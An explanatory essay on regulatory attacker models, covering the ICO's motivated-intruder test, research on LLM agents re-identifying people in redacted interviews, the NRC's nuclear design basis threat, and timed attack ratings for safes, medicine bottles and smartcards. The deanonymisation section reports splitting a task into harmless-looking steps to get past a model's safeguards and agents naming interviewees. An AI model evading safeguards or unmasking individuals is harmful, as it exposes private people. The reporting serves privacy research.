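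In 2006 Netflix published film ratings by 500,000 subscribers, which it considered anonymous. Researchers compared them with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, identified the records of known users and uncovered their apparent political preferences. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, uses this example in its guidance *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*

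The ICO also gives an invented table listing the age band and hospital area of six COVID-19 patients. Only one patient is in their twenties, so if the table covers the first week of admissions in part of South London, a news report about an unusually young patient might be enough to identify that person. A publisher could drop the hospital area and merge the ages into two bands, 20–59 and 60–79, so that every patient has the same entries as two others. Statisticians call this k-anonymity, here with k = 3. It works for tables because the publisher can choose which columns to remove or make less precise, but it doesn't work the same way for text without columns, such as an interview or a forum post.

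### Means reasonably likely to be used

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Recital 26, an explanatory passage in its preamble, sets the test for whether someone is identifiable. An organisation must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, whether by itself or by anyone else. It must judge this by objective factors such as cost, time, the technology available when it handles the data, and "technological developments". If no such means exist, the data are anonymous and the GDPR does not apply. The UK kept the same test after leaving the EU.

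Under Recital 26, whether data is personal depends on what somebody else is reasonably likely to do, whereas negligence depends on the defendant's own care. An organisation that carefully removes every name therefore still holds personal data if an outsider could easily work out who the people are.

The EU Court of Justice interpreted an earlier version of this test in *Breyer* (2016). Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal websites storing visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify a device's internet connection. The website operator could not identify a visitor from the IP address alone, but the visitor's internet provider could. The court held that IP addresses were personal data for the operator if it had legal means of getting the provider's information, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. Means do not count if the law prohibits them, or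 if they would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

*EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned pseudonymised data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular after it failed in 2017. The SRB passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte with random codes in place of names, and only the SRB could link the codes back to people (datenschutz notizen). The court held that such data may be personal for the organisation that can link the codes to people, but not for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone. This did not excuse the SRB from telling contributors which organisations would receive their comments. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the court judged that duty from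 the SRB's own viewpoint at the time of collection.

The law firm White & Case (2026) contrasts a broad reading of personal data in *Breyer* with a more subjective one in *EDPS v SRB*. The difference seems smaller than that, because *Breyer* also depended on what a particular website operator could realistically obtain. Under both judgments, a court has to know who the likely adversary is to decide whether the data are safe.

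### The imagined intruder

The ICO turns Recital 26 into a test based on an imagined "motivated intruder" who wants to identify somebody in the data. Organisations must use the test when they assess supposedly anonymous information, and the tribunal that hears British information rights appeals also uses it.

The intruder is reasonably competent and can use the internet, libraries and public documents. They may question people who know the target or advertise for such people to come forward. The ICO's list of likely sources includes the electoral roll, church records, genealogy websites, social media, press archives and, in the current version, generative AI chatbots.

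Earlier versions of the test assumed a weaker intruder. Under the ICO's 2012 code of practice, the intruder had no hacking skills or specialist equipment and would not commit a crime such as burglary to get at secure data. The law firm DWF (2021) reported that a 2021 draft still described someone with "no prior knowledge". The ICO now tells organisations to consider what the intruder may already know, since an estranged partner or a colleague can recognise details that a stranger would not. It also warns that an intruder may use specialist equipment or break the law if the data are valuable enough. Organisations holding financial data or confidential files should therefore consider intruders with stronger skills and tools.

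An organisation need not consider every theoretical possibility of identification. Doctors and financial advisers bound by professional confidentiality are unlikely intruders unless they have a reason to break it, such as money. An educated guess does not count as identification, even if it is right.

An organisation can run the test with its own staff, hire outsiders such as ethical hackers, or do both. The testers work with the data as a recipient would see it and try to identify the people in it. The ICO advises starting with recorded information and established facts, because it is easier to find out what is on a public register than what a neighbour knows. The organisation must document and justify its conclusion. Public release calls for the strictest assessment, while contracts and access controls can reduce the risk when only a defined group receives the data.

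The ICO does not specify how many hours or pounds count as reasonable effort, whereas smartcard testers rate attacks using a points score. British case law has not set a threshold either. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, the *Spivack* case confirmed that no fixed rule requires authorities to withhold small datasets. The lack of a threshold lets testers use their judgment about unusual data, but two competent testers could reach different conclusions about the same file.

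### Language models as intruders

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI. By the next month, Li (2026) had identified six of 24 scientists by name, as reported in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*. Li used a language model with web search to compare the research projects the scientists described with published papers, and split the work into harmless-looking steps so that the model's safeguards would not block it.

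In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 of the scientists without splitting up the task. Their agent, a model that can search the web and decide its own next steps, appeared to identify nine. It gave names for two others, but the profiles did not fit, and it gave no name for the remaining 22. Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check these matches, because the true names are secret.

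Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and account handles, then gave the agent a summary of what each user had revealed in posts. It correctly named 226 users (67 per cent), and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a dedicated human investigator might need hours. The researchers acknowledge that these users were probably easier to find than most people who post under a pseudonym, because they had never hidden who they were.

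In a larger experiment, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When they tuned the method so that 99 per cent of its answers were right, it found 45.1 per cent of the matches. An adaptation of the method that researchers had used on the Netflix data found 0.1 per cent.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested how far editing a text protects the people it describes. They found 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to public pages about themselves. A model used this information to write an interview with each person, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. The researchers then told 15 model set-ups to name the interviewees, and hid search results from the original forum. The five best set-ups identified 47 to 48 per cent of the interviewees, taking an average of 41 to 258 seconds. Without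 web search, three models that anyone can download identified 15 to 28 per cent from what they had learned in training.

These rates do not apply to the general public, because Wen and Li chose people with public pages. When they searched all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews, they found 43 matches (3.4 per cent) that passed several rounds of checking. That is still a lot for a dataset that is supposed to identify nobody, and the ICO suggests that publishers of large datasets consider the risk of even one or a few people being identified.

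The ICO's exception for educated guesses is less reassuring than it might seem, because an intruder can use a model's confidence ratings to discard most of the bad guesses without checking them. Wen and Li asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer. In the six strongest set-ups with web search, the share of correct names was between 18 and 45 per cent across all answers, and between 89 and 97 per cent across those rated high or very high.

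### When reasonable effort gets cheaper

Lermen and colleagues argue that the models mostly use clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, and that the main change is in cost. Cost is one of the factors in Recital 26, and it also affects how strong a motive the intruder needs. Suppose an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the name is worth V to the intruder. The attempt is worth making if

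pV > c

If a human investigator charges $250 per attempt and succeeds two times in three, hiring one is worthwhile only when the name is worth more than $375. An agent that costs $4 per attempt and succeeds equally often lowers that threshold to $6. Trying to identify all 10,000 people in a dataset would cost $2.5 million with the investigator and $40,000 with the agent. The investigator's price is invented, but a gap close to this size would make identification worthwhile for people who are merely curious and for companies that want to identify everyone in a file.

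Wen and Li's results also show how a precaution can stop working even when the data stay the same. They tested several ways of altering 143 transcripts that at least one set-up had already identified. The table gives the percentage identified by each of two OpenAI models with web search, released in April 2025 and July 2026, and the average for all 12 set-ups in this experiment.

| Precaution | GPT-4.1 Mini (2025) | GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning setting (2026) | Average of 12 set-ups |
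|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 95.1 | 75.1 |
| Software masks names and places | 26.6 | 79.0 | 62.0 |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 18.9 | 65.0 | 45.9 |
| False details replace true ones | 15.4 | 46.2 | 34.2 |
| Instruction to the model not to identify anyone | 38.5 | 0.0 | 21.6 |

A publisher who tested masked transcripts against the 2025 model would have seen about a quarter of these people identified. The 2026 model identified more than three-quarters from the same text. Some of this gap may reflect size, since GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even for 2025, and the sample excluded people whom no model could find. But masking is common practice for large text releases, and at least one model identified the person in 85.3 per cent of the masked transcripts. Masking changed only 0.42 per cent of the characters, and a job description combined with a project and a date can identify someone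 without a name. Substituting false details worked better, but it makes the text less accurate, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

The newer model did best when told not to identify anyone. The company running the model can use that instruction as a safeguard, but an intruder has no reason to include it and can remove it from a downloaded model. Across all the set-ups, the model had already found the name in its searches in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld it.

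The Anthropic interviews are weaker evidence that anonymity weakens over time, because Li identified people from the interviews within about a month of their release. The tools to do this already existed, so a test with a model available at the time might have revealed the problem before publication.

### Reassessment and its limits

Recital 26 mentions technological developments, but does not specify how many years ahead an organisation must look. The ICO partly addresses this by telling organisations to review their assessments periodically, and more often for highly sensitive data. They should also reassess when a new kind of attack appears, when somebody releases a dataset that could help an intruder, when the purpose of the data changes, and before giving new recipients access. A recipient who finds that it can identify people must treat the data as personal and tell the organisation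 that supplied it.

In one of the ICO's examples, a public authority releases statistics about a programme's participants every year for three years. In the fourth year it refuses to release them, because there are fewer participants, a prominent event has given people a motive to identify them, and more information about them is public. The authority can withhold the new figures, but the first three sets are already out, and the ICO admits that it is almost impossible to retract data after a public release. Reassessment therefore protects people mainly when the organisation still controls access. A developer that lets anyone download an AI model likewise cannot recall the copies if the model proves more dangerous than expected.

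This arrangement also puts the burden on whoever holds the data, even when somebody else has made identification easier. Wen and Li want AI developers to test for re-identification before they release a model. The ICO's guidance is under review following the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and may change.

EU lawmakers are arguing over whose ability to identify a person should count. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have narrowed the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily be personal just because somebody could identify the person. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected. Wiewiórowski said the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White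 reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). A September draft would have stated that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, 2026). A working paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed moving part of Recital 26 into the binding text and having the Board specify criteria for effective pseudonymisation. Such criteria would make the test more predictable, but the Board would have to keep revising them as models improve.

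None of this is law yet. According to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and negotiations with the member states can begin only after that.

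## Nuclear plants and the largest reasonable threat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, specifies in advance the attack that a plant's own guards must be able to defeat, whereas the ICO leaves its motivated intruder's time and budget open. The NRC calls this description the "design basis threat". It covers the attackers' organisation, training, weapons, vehicles and inside help. The version for power reactors concerns sabotage that could release radiation, and a second version covers theft of weapons-usable material from certain fuel plants.

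### The 2003 orders

In the 1990s, a US nuclear plant had to be able to defeat three attackers helped by one insider, who would give them information but not fight. These figures come from a 2010 article in Nuclear Engineering International by Edwin Lyman, a scientist at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center, but otherwise the threat that plants had to prepare for had changed little since the 1970s, when experts assumed that intelligence agencies would detect any larger conspiracy. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers attacked in four teams after months of undetected planning inside the United States.

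On 29 April 2003 the NRC ordered operators to prepare for a stronger attacker. The agency called this attacker the "largest reasonable threat" that a regulated private guard force should have to meet under existing law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. Operators had to strengthen their guard forces, add patrols and barriers, check vehicles further from the plant and screen workers more thoroughly. *Nuclear Engineering International* reported at the time that they had 18 months to comply. The new number of attackers is secret. *Time* magazine reported in 2005 that it was less than double the old one, which would mean four or five if the old figure was three.

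"Reasonable" here refers to what the NRC can expect guards to defend against, rather than to the size of attack that is likely. An operator may therefore not have to plan for a very large attack, even if it is quite plausible.

### What the 2007 rule makes public

In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress told the NRC to revise its definition of the threat by formal rule and to consider at least twelve factors. The twelve were the September 2001 attacks; physical, cyber and biochemical threats; large coordinated teams; help from several employees; suicide attacks; attacks by water and air; large explosives and modern weapons; attackers who know how a plant works; long-lasting fires; attacks on shipments of spent fuel; emergency planning; and theft of nuclear material.

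The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider these factors but did not have to adopt them. Its final rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007), left out attack by aircraft and fire, which the agency regarded as a result of an attack and not a feature of an attacker. The agency explicitly named cyber attack after a commenter asked it to.

| Feature | What the rule makes public |
|---|---|
| Organisation | One group, several groups, individuals or a mixture, using one or more entry points |
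| Skill and commitment | Military training, willingness to kill or die, and enough knowledge to find the equipment that matters |
| Inside help | Active, such as disabling alarms or joining the attack, or passive, such as supplying information; no longer limited to one person |
| Weapons | Automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy, explosives, incapacitating agents |
| Vehicles | Land vehicles and boats, including vehicle bombs coordinated with an assault |
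| Cyber attack | Included, but not described |

The number of attackers, the size of the bombs and the exact weapons appear only in separate documents for people with security clearance and a need to know. This gives operators a precise standard to meet, which LabMD never got from the FTC, without revealing to attackers how many people they would need to exceed it.

These documents are legally guidance, so the NRC can revise them without a new rule as long as it stays within the public wording. In the new rule, the NRC deliberately loosened some of that wording by changing "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons to "including", which leaves room for heavier weapons.

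The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept secret the number of attackers that plants had to be able to repel. Citizens' groups called this secret rulemaking, and industry groups feared that the agency could raise the threat that plants had to defend against without consulting them. The agency replied that people could comment on the number without seeing it, and that many had. But commenters could not find out whether the agency had followed their advice.

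Operators must be able to defeat this attacker with "high assurance", a phrase with no percentage attached. The regulations require a security program to provide high assurance that the plant does not pose an "unreasonable risk" to public health and safety, so even with a detailed description of the attacker, the requirement still depends on a reasonableness standard. The 2007 rule makes one part of the requirement concrete by saying that a defence has to work against every form of organisation in the table. A plan that can stop one concentrated group but not several small ones fails.

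### How the NRC chose its attacker

NRC staff studied the size of the groups behind hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large groups. They separately examined terrorists' training manuals and the few known attacks on protected sites, and other federal agencies reviewed the results. The staff considered tactics that potential attackers had used, discussed or trained for. They did not try to cover the worst case, because there is no limit to the attacks somebody can imagine.

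Even the size of a known attack can be hard to settle. Some commenters wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number involved in the September 2001 attacks. The agency pointed out that one government report had counted four separate hijackings, while the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. The largest group that day therefore had either five members or 19, depending on the count.

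The NRC then limited the threat to what private guards could reasonably defeat. Guards generally have access only to weapons that civilians can own, and the agency thought it unreasonable to require them to defeat an attack that only military weapons could stop. It denied that cost influenced this limit. Under a 1987 appeals court decision, the NRC may not consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, although it may when deciding how operators should comply. The Hand formula, by contrast, always weighs the burden of a precaution.

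The legal limit on weapons may explain why guards do not have to shoot down aircraft, but it does not explain why they should have to defeat five attackers and not fifteen, since an operator could lawfully hire more guards. Somebody has to decide how many guards a company can reasonably employ, and cost presumably affects that decision.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had similar doubts. In 2006 it found that NRC staff had shortened their list of weapons after industry objected, and that the commissioners had rejected two more. Lyman writes that those two were widely believed to be rocket-propelled grenades and .50-calibre sniper rifles. The GAO urged the NRC to remove the appearance that it had based the threat on what industry considered feasible to defend against. The commissioners later barred staff from considering the cost to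 operators when evaluating new attacker capabilities. In January 2009 a staff proposal to strengthen the secret part of the official threat failed on a 2–2 vote, with one seat vacant, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. According to Lyman, a significant gap remained in 2010 between the official threat and the largest one that intelligence agencies considered credible.

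Every power reactor must be defended against the same assumed attacker. One commenter wanted the assumed threat to vary with a plant's location and surrounding population, but the agency replied that operators already adapt their defences to each site. Under the Hand formula, the operator of a plant near a large city would owe more care than the operator of a remote one, because a release there would harm more people. Attackers may prefer plants near large cities for the same reason. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, recalls that al-Qaeda considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York in 2001.

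### Enemies of the United States

In 1967, amid fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, the NRC's predecessor ruled that operators did not have to protect their plants against "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The literal meaning of "other person" could include a terrorist group. Some commenters on the 2007 rule asked why al-Qaeda did not count as an enemy.

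The NRC answered that the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, not on who sent them. Operators must be ready for any force that fits the threat's description. Guards would still fight a stronger force, with what the agency calls a "graded reduction in effectiveness", but operators share responsibility for planning for that case with the police, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the military.

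Commenters wanted a clear boundary between the operator's duties and the government's. The agency said that this was neither possible nor desirable, and that joint planning would work better. Gregory Jaczko, one of its five commissioners, disagreed. He wrote in the voting record, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007), that the agency had not adequately defined an enemy of the state. He wanted the operator's duties to end at the point where extending them would require the government to promote private paramilitary forces. For attacks beyond that point, he proposed teams of federal, state and local police who would train together at nuclear plants.

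A dispute in Connecticut shows how a precaution can be left out when responsibility for security is split between a plant's operator and the government. In August 2003 the Department of Homeland Security offered to pay for a floating barrier to protect the water intake at the Millstone plant. The operator, Dominion, declined and later said the barrier would have had minimal impact. The NRC did not intervene because its rules did not require a barrier, and the department had no power to require one. Between 2005 and 2007 the department reviewed security at 65 nuclear sites and identified about 1,800 possible improvements, but it could not impose those either.

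Using federal guards would have removed the boundary. The NRC opposed the idea because it would split command at the plant between two groups of employees. The agency also estimated that the government would need more than 7,000 new staff and perhaps over $1 billion a year.

### The dispute over aircraft

About 820 of the 919 comments on the 2007 rule supported shielding reactors from aircraft with "beamhenges", large frames of steel beams and cables, or similar barriers. The NRC refused to include aircraft in the threat that plants must defend against. Shooting down an airliner takes military weapons, and guards would have very little time to identify a hostile plane and get permission to fire. The agency considered airport security and the air force better able to deal with the danger.

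But this argument does not rule out a steel barrier, which is not a weapon. The NRC rejected barriers because it judged existing measures to be enough. Since 2002, operators had been required to plan for the loss of large areas of a plant to fire or explosion. The agency's studies of a few plants had also found that a crash was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radiation to affect public health. It has not published those studies in full.

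Four commissioners approved the rule. One of them, Edward McGaffigan, wrote that beamhenges would add "almost no additional protection at exorbitant cost". Jaczko approved it only in part, but he accepted the exclusion of aircraft crashes because of the plans for fires and explosions. He objected that the rule did not cover attackers who arrive by air and did not clearly cover several vehicle bombs at once. He also wanted new reactors to be able to withstand a crash.

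Critics replied that after September 2001 nobody could call such an attack far-fetched. Lyman also quotes a 2003 interview in which McGaffigan told the NRC's inspector general that the agency's study of a Boeing 767 flying at 450 miles an hour was "not going to have the same results" as those the industry had publicised. Operators improved their plans between that interview and his later vote, so the two are consistent. But outsiders cannot check whether those improvements were enough without seeing the studies.

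In February 2009 the commissioners voted 3–1 to require an aircraft impact assessment for every new reactor. The designer must show that either the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact, and that either the spent fuel would stay cooled or its pool would stay intact. One such assessment soon found that a plane would not get through the containment of a General Electric-Hitachi design but would break into the building housing an emergency cooling system, so the designers added an independent source of water. Existing reactors were exempt from the assessment.

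Opponents also challenged the 2007 rule in court and lost in the Ninth Circuit in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). Judges reviewing such a rule mainly ask whether the agency considered the relevant matters and explained its choice, so the decision is not evidence that a plant would survive a crash. Courts disagreed about whether the NRC had to consider terrorism in its environmental reviews. The Ninth Circuit held in 2006 that it did for a spent fuel store in California, while the Third Circuit held in 2009 that it did not when renewing the licence of a plant in New Jersey. The NRC had argued that the effects of a terrorist attack were not "reasonably foreseeable", even though it was also telling guards what kind of attack to expect.

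### Mock attacks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the guards with "force-on-force" exercises, in which a mock attacking team tries to reach and destroy a "target set", a group of components whose loss would damage the nuclear fuel. According to the NRC's *Protecting Our Nation*, a full inspection takes several weeks and combines tabletop drills with simulated combat. Weapons fire blanks and laser pulses, and sensors record the hits. One shift of guards takes part while another protects the plant. The defenders know the time of the attack to within several hours but don't know the plan, and they face several scenarios over several days.

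Before 2001, the agency ran these exercises about once every eight years. Three attackers destroyed a full target set at nearly half the sites, even though plant managers had months of notice. Failing was not a violation, so the agency had limited power to make operators fix the problems. Since then, the exercises have become compulsory, at least once every three years. If the attackers destroy a full target set, the operator must add temporary protection, such as extra patrols, usually before the inspectors leave.

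Results improved even though the attacking force had grown. In 2008, guards failed to protect a target set twice in 24 inspections. In 2012, the attackers destroyed or damaged a complete target set once in 23 inspections. Eleven of the 2012 inspections found some deficiency, but 19 of the 23 findings were of low significance.

These figures call for caution because they count a narrow win the same as an easy one. The exercises also miss problems that arise on an ordinary night, such as guards falling asleep, since guards who expect a mock attack within a few hours are likely to stay awake. After September 2001 some guards worked six 12-hour shifts a week, and in 2007 a whistleblower filmed guards sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.

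The mock attackers' independence was also in doubt. From late 2004, Wackenhut managed their team. The company guarded many of the plants and had been accused of cheating in similar exercises for the Department of Energy. The NRC replied that no team member could attack his or her own plant, and that the agency itself designed, ran and evaluated the exercises.

### What a successful defence proves

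Fixing the attacker in advance lets a regulator find a weak defence before anyone exploits it, with no hindsight involved. But the result applies only to that attacker. Let *a* be the yearly probability of an attack that fits the design basis threat and *f* the chance that the guards fail to stop it. Let *b* be the yearly probability of a stronger attack and *g* the chance that they fail to stop that one. For small probabilities, the yearly risk of a successful attack is roughly

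af + bg

The exercises give evidence about *f*. Suppose that *f* is 5 per cent, *g* is 50 per cent, *a* is 1 in 1,000 and *b* is 1 in 10,000. The two terms are then equal, and the total risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. If *b* were also 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 1 in 1,800, but the exercise results would be the same.

McGaffigan thought the second term was small for two reasons. Plants averaged about 25 security officers per shift, defending protected positions behind several layers of fences and barriers, so attackers would probably need several times as many people to be confident of winning. A group that large would also have to train together, which would make it easier to detect.

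The first argument is about *g*, and the NRC could test it by running exercises against a larger force. It may be weaker at some plants than at others, since the rules require only ten armed responders. Exercises at a plant can't test the second argument, which is about *b*. The September 2001 hijackers avoided detection, although McGaffigan saw no evidence that they had paramilitary training.

### Changes in 2026

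In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, and the exercises were among the first parts of the security system to change. In April 2026 the commissioners voted to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). After that, operators will run the exercises and NRC staff will observe one. In February the staff had recommended a smaller change, with two exercises and an option for operators to help write the scenarios. Once operators run the exercises, the NRC will no longer be able to defend them, as it did in 2007, by pointing out that it runs them itself.

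On 23 June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a much wider rewrite of its security rules. In *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, it promised to replace prescriptive requirements with performance-based ones, concentrate on "credible risks" and reduce unnecessary burdens. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the proposal would let owners dramatically weaken their defences to save money. Performance-based rules depend heavily on good tests, so the two changes are riskier together than either would be alone.

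The public definition of the threat appears to have stayed the same until at least late October. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) described a different rule, about evidence for licence applications, as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under Trump's order. The secret figures could have changed by then, because the NRC can change the assumed number of attackers or their weapons without publishing a new rule.

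## Timed attack tests for safes, medicine bottles and smartcards

The standard tests for safes, medicine bottles and smartcards measure the attacker's effort, unlike the ICO's motivated intruder test and the NRC's mock attacks.

### Safes

Many American safes carry a rating such as TL-15 or TL-30 under UL 687, a standard from the testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories. The dealer Safe and Vault Store explains that TL stands for "tool" and the number is the "net working time", in minutes, that the safe must withstand. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so testers can stop to think or change a drill bit without losing time.

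For a TL-15 rating, testers may use common hand tools, picking tools, portable electric tools, grinding points, carbide drills and devices that apply pressure, according to *Safe Burglary Ratings Explained*. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* says the two testers use the same tools for TL-30 but have twice as long. They succeed if they open the door or make a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face, according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*. Neither rating tests the sides or back. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) has separate classes that do, such as TL-30X6, and another for safes that also resist cutting torches.

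A rating in minutes is useful to an owner with an alarm, who needs the safe to last until somebody arrives. *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), a paper from the European Security Systems Association (ESSA), an industry body, concludes that a timed rating usually understates a safe's resistance because laboratories usually work several times faster than burglars. Laboratories test safes regularly, study the drawings and get several tries.

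ESSA also objects that a minute with a screwdriver counts the same as a minute with a heavy tool that might set off the alarm. The American standard for cash machines has two levels, each with a 15-minute test. ESSA considers the higher level at least four times as secure as the lower because the permitted tools differ.

The European standard, EN 1143-1, scores the tools as well as the time. CEN's *Secure storage units* (2017), the European standards body's draft of a new edition, gives every tool two values. The coefficient, in resistance units per minute, reflects how well the tool works and how much its noise or smoke would give a burglar away. The basic value is a fixed number of units for the trouble of obtaining the tool, carrying it to the site and knowing how to use it. A safe's resistance to an attack is

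V = cT + b

where T is the total working time in minutes, c is the highest coefficient among the tools used, and b is the sum of their basic values.

Suppose testers can open a safe in 16 minutes with small hand tools that have a coefficient of 5 and basic values adding up to 10. That attack scores 5 × 16 + 10 = 90 units. They can also open it in six minutes with a disc cutter and a crowbar, which have a highest coefficient of 10 and basic values adding up to 42. That attack scores 10 × 6 + 42 = 102 units. On time alone, the safe would survive 15 minutes of the hand tools but not of the cutter. The European score makes the hand tools the slightly greater danger, because a burglar can carry them easily and use them quietly. (The tool values are invented, but they are within the range of the 2012 edition.)

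The lowest score determines the grade. For an open door or a hole about 35 centimetres across, CEN requires 80 units for grade II, 120 for grade III and 1,350 for grade X. The safe in the example would be grade II if it also scored at least 50 against an attempt to make a smaller hole. According to Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), which reproduces the 2012 edition, international banks and high-end jewellers generally need grade V. Safes must therefore withstand more effort when their contents are more valuable, whereas the NRC assumes the same attacker at every power reactor.

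These numbers are less objective than they look. ESSA accepts that somebody has to assign the tool values subjectively, and CEN notes that the results depend on the testing team's skill. Two laboratories might well disagree about a safe that scores close to 120. But they would be applying the same test, unlike the two experts in Judge Tjoflat's imagined hearing.

### Medicine bottles

Professionals stand in for burglars when safes are tested, but the American test for child-resistant packaging uses real children. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) requires such packaging for many medicines and household chemicals under a 1970 law. CPSC's *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) describes the test in detail.

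Testers recruit 50 children aged 42 to 51 months and see them in pairs somewhere familiar, such as their nursery school. Each child gets a package and has five minutes to open it. If either child fails, the tester opens another package in front of them, at normal speed and without explaining how. The tester then tells them that they can use their teeth if they want to, unless both have already done so, and gives them five more minutes. The children may bang the package on the floor, discuss it and watch each other.

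According to CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, at least 85 per cent of the children must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80 per cent must fail over the full ten. The demonstration after the first five minutes matters because a child at home has probably seen a parent open the bottle.

A package passes with the first group of 50 children if no more than three open it within five minutes and no more than five within ten minutes. It fails at once if 11 open it within five minutes or 15 within ten minutes. If the result falls between these limits, the testers add further groups of 50, up to a total of 200 children. A package is unlikely to pass early by luck. If a fifth of all such children could open it within ten minutes, it would pass with the first group at most about 5 per cent of the time.

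For pills in individual blisters, a child defeats the package by opening more than eight blisters, or however many hold enough to seriously harm a child weighing 25 pounds, whichever is fewer. Most of the children in the test weigh more than that, so the package has to withstand older, more skilled children while the harm threshold is set for a smaller child.

The package must also pass a test with 100 adults aged 50 to 70, because a bottle that nobody can open would pass the children's test. Half of the adults are at least 60, and 70 per cent are women. Each has five minutes to open and close the package using only the printed instructions, then one minute to do the same with an identical package. At least 90 per cent of the adults must manage both.

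Until the 1990s the adults in the test were 18 to 45 years old. CPSC had been receiving complaints since 1970 that some packages were too hard to open, according to Packaging World's *Elder-Friendly Rules May Eliminate Some Child-Resistant Packages*. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) replaced these younger adults with the older adults. A bottle that is too hard to open may also protect children less, since an adult who struggles with the cap may leave it off.

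The Sedona test for data security also counts inconvenience to users, but a large enough gain in safety can outweigh it. The medicine bottle test has a separate pass mark for adults, so a bottle that too many adults cannot open fails, however well it keeps children out. An AI developer faces a similar temptation to trade usefulness for safety, because a model that refuses every question about chemistry or computer security is hard to misuse but gives little help to chemists and security engineers.

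The adult test excludes people whose illness or disability would interfere, and testers replace anyone who fails to open the package and then cannot manage two ordinary bottles. For prescription medicines, the law provides for such people by letting a pharmacist supply an ordinary bottle if the patient or doctor asks for one.

This test is unusually good evidence because four-year-olds are easy to recruit and do not study earlier bottles to find weaknesses. A bottle can pass even if 40 of 200 children open it. That pass mark suits a danger that threatens one household at a time, but for a power grid, one successful attacker in 200 could be too many.

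### Smartcards

Smartcards, such as bank cards with chips, face attackers who do study earlier products. Laboratories evaluate them under the Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products. A certificate means that an independent laboratory has evaluated particular security functions to a stated depth. *Common Criteria in 2026* (2026), by the testing company QIMA, stresses that a certificate does not mean the product is secure.

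The laboratory scores each attack it finds by its "attack potential". *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, divides an attack into two phases. Identification means devising the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation means repeating it on another card, which ENISA assumes somebody else does by following the first attacker's instructions. The laboratory scores five factors in each phase and adds up all the points.

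| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0, under a day 1/3, under a week 2/4, under a month 3/6, over a month 5/8, over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 4/3, critical 6/5, known to only a few individuals 9/not practical |
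| Access, in sample cards needed | Under 10 0/0, under 30 1/2, under 100 2/4, over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0, standard 1/2, specialised 3/4, bespoke 5/6, several bespoke kinds 7/8 |

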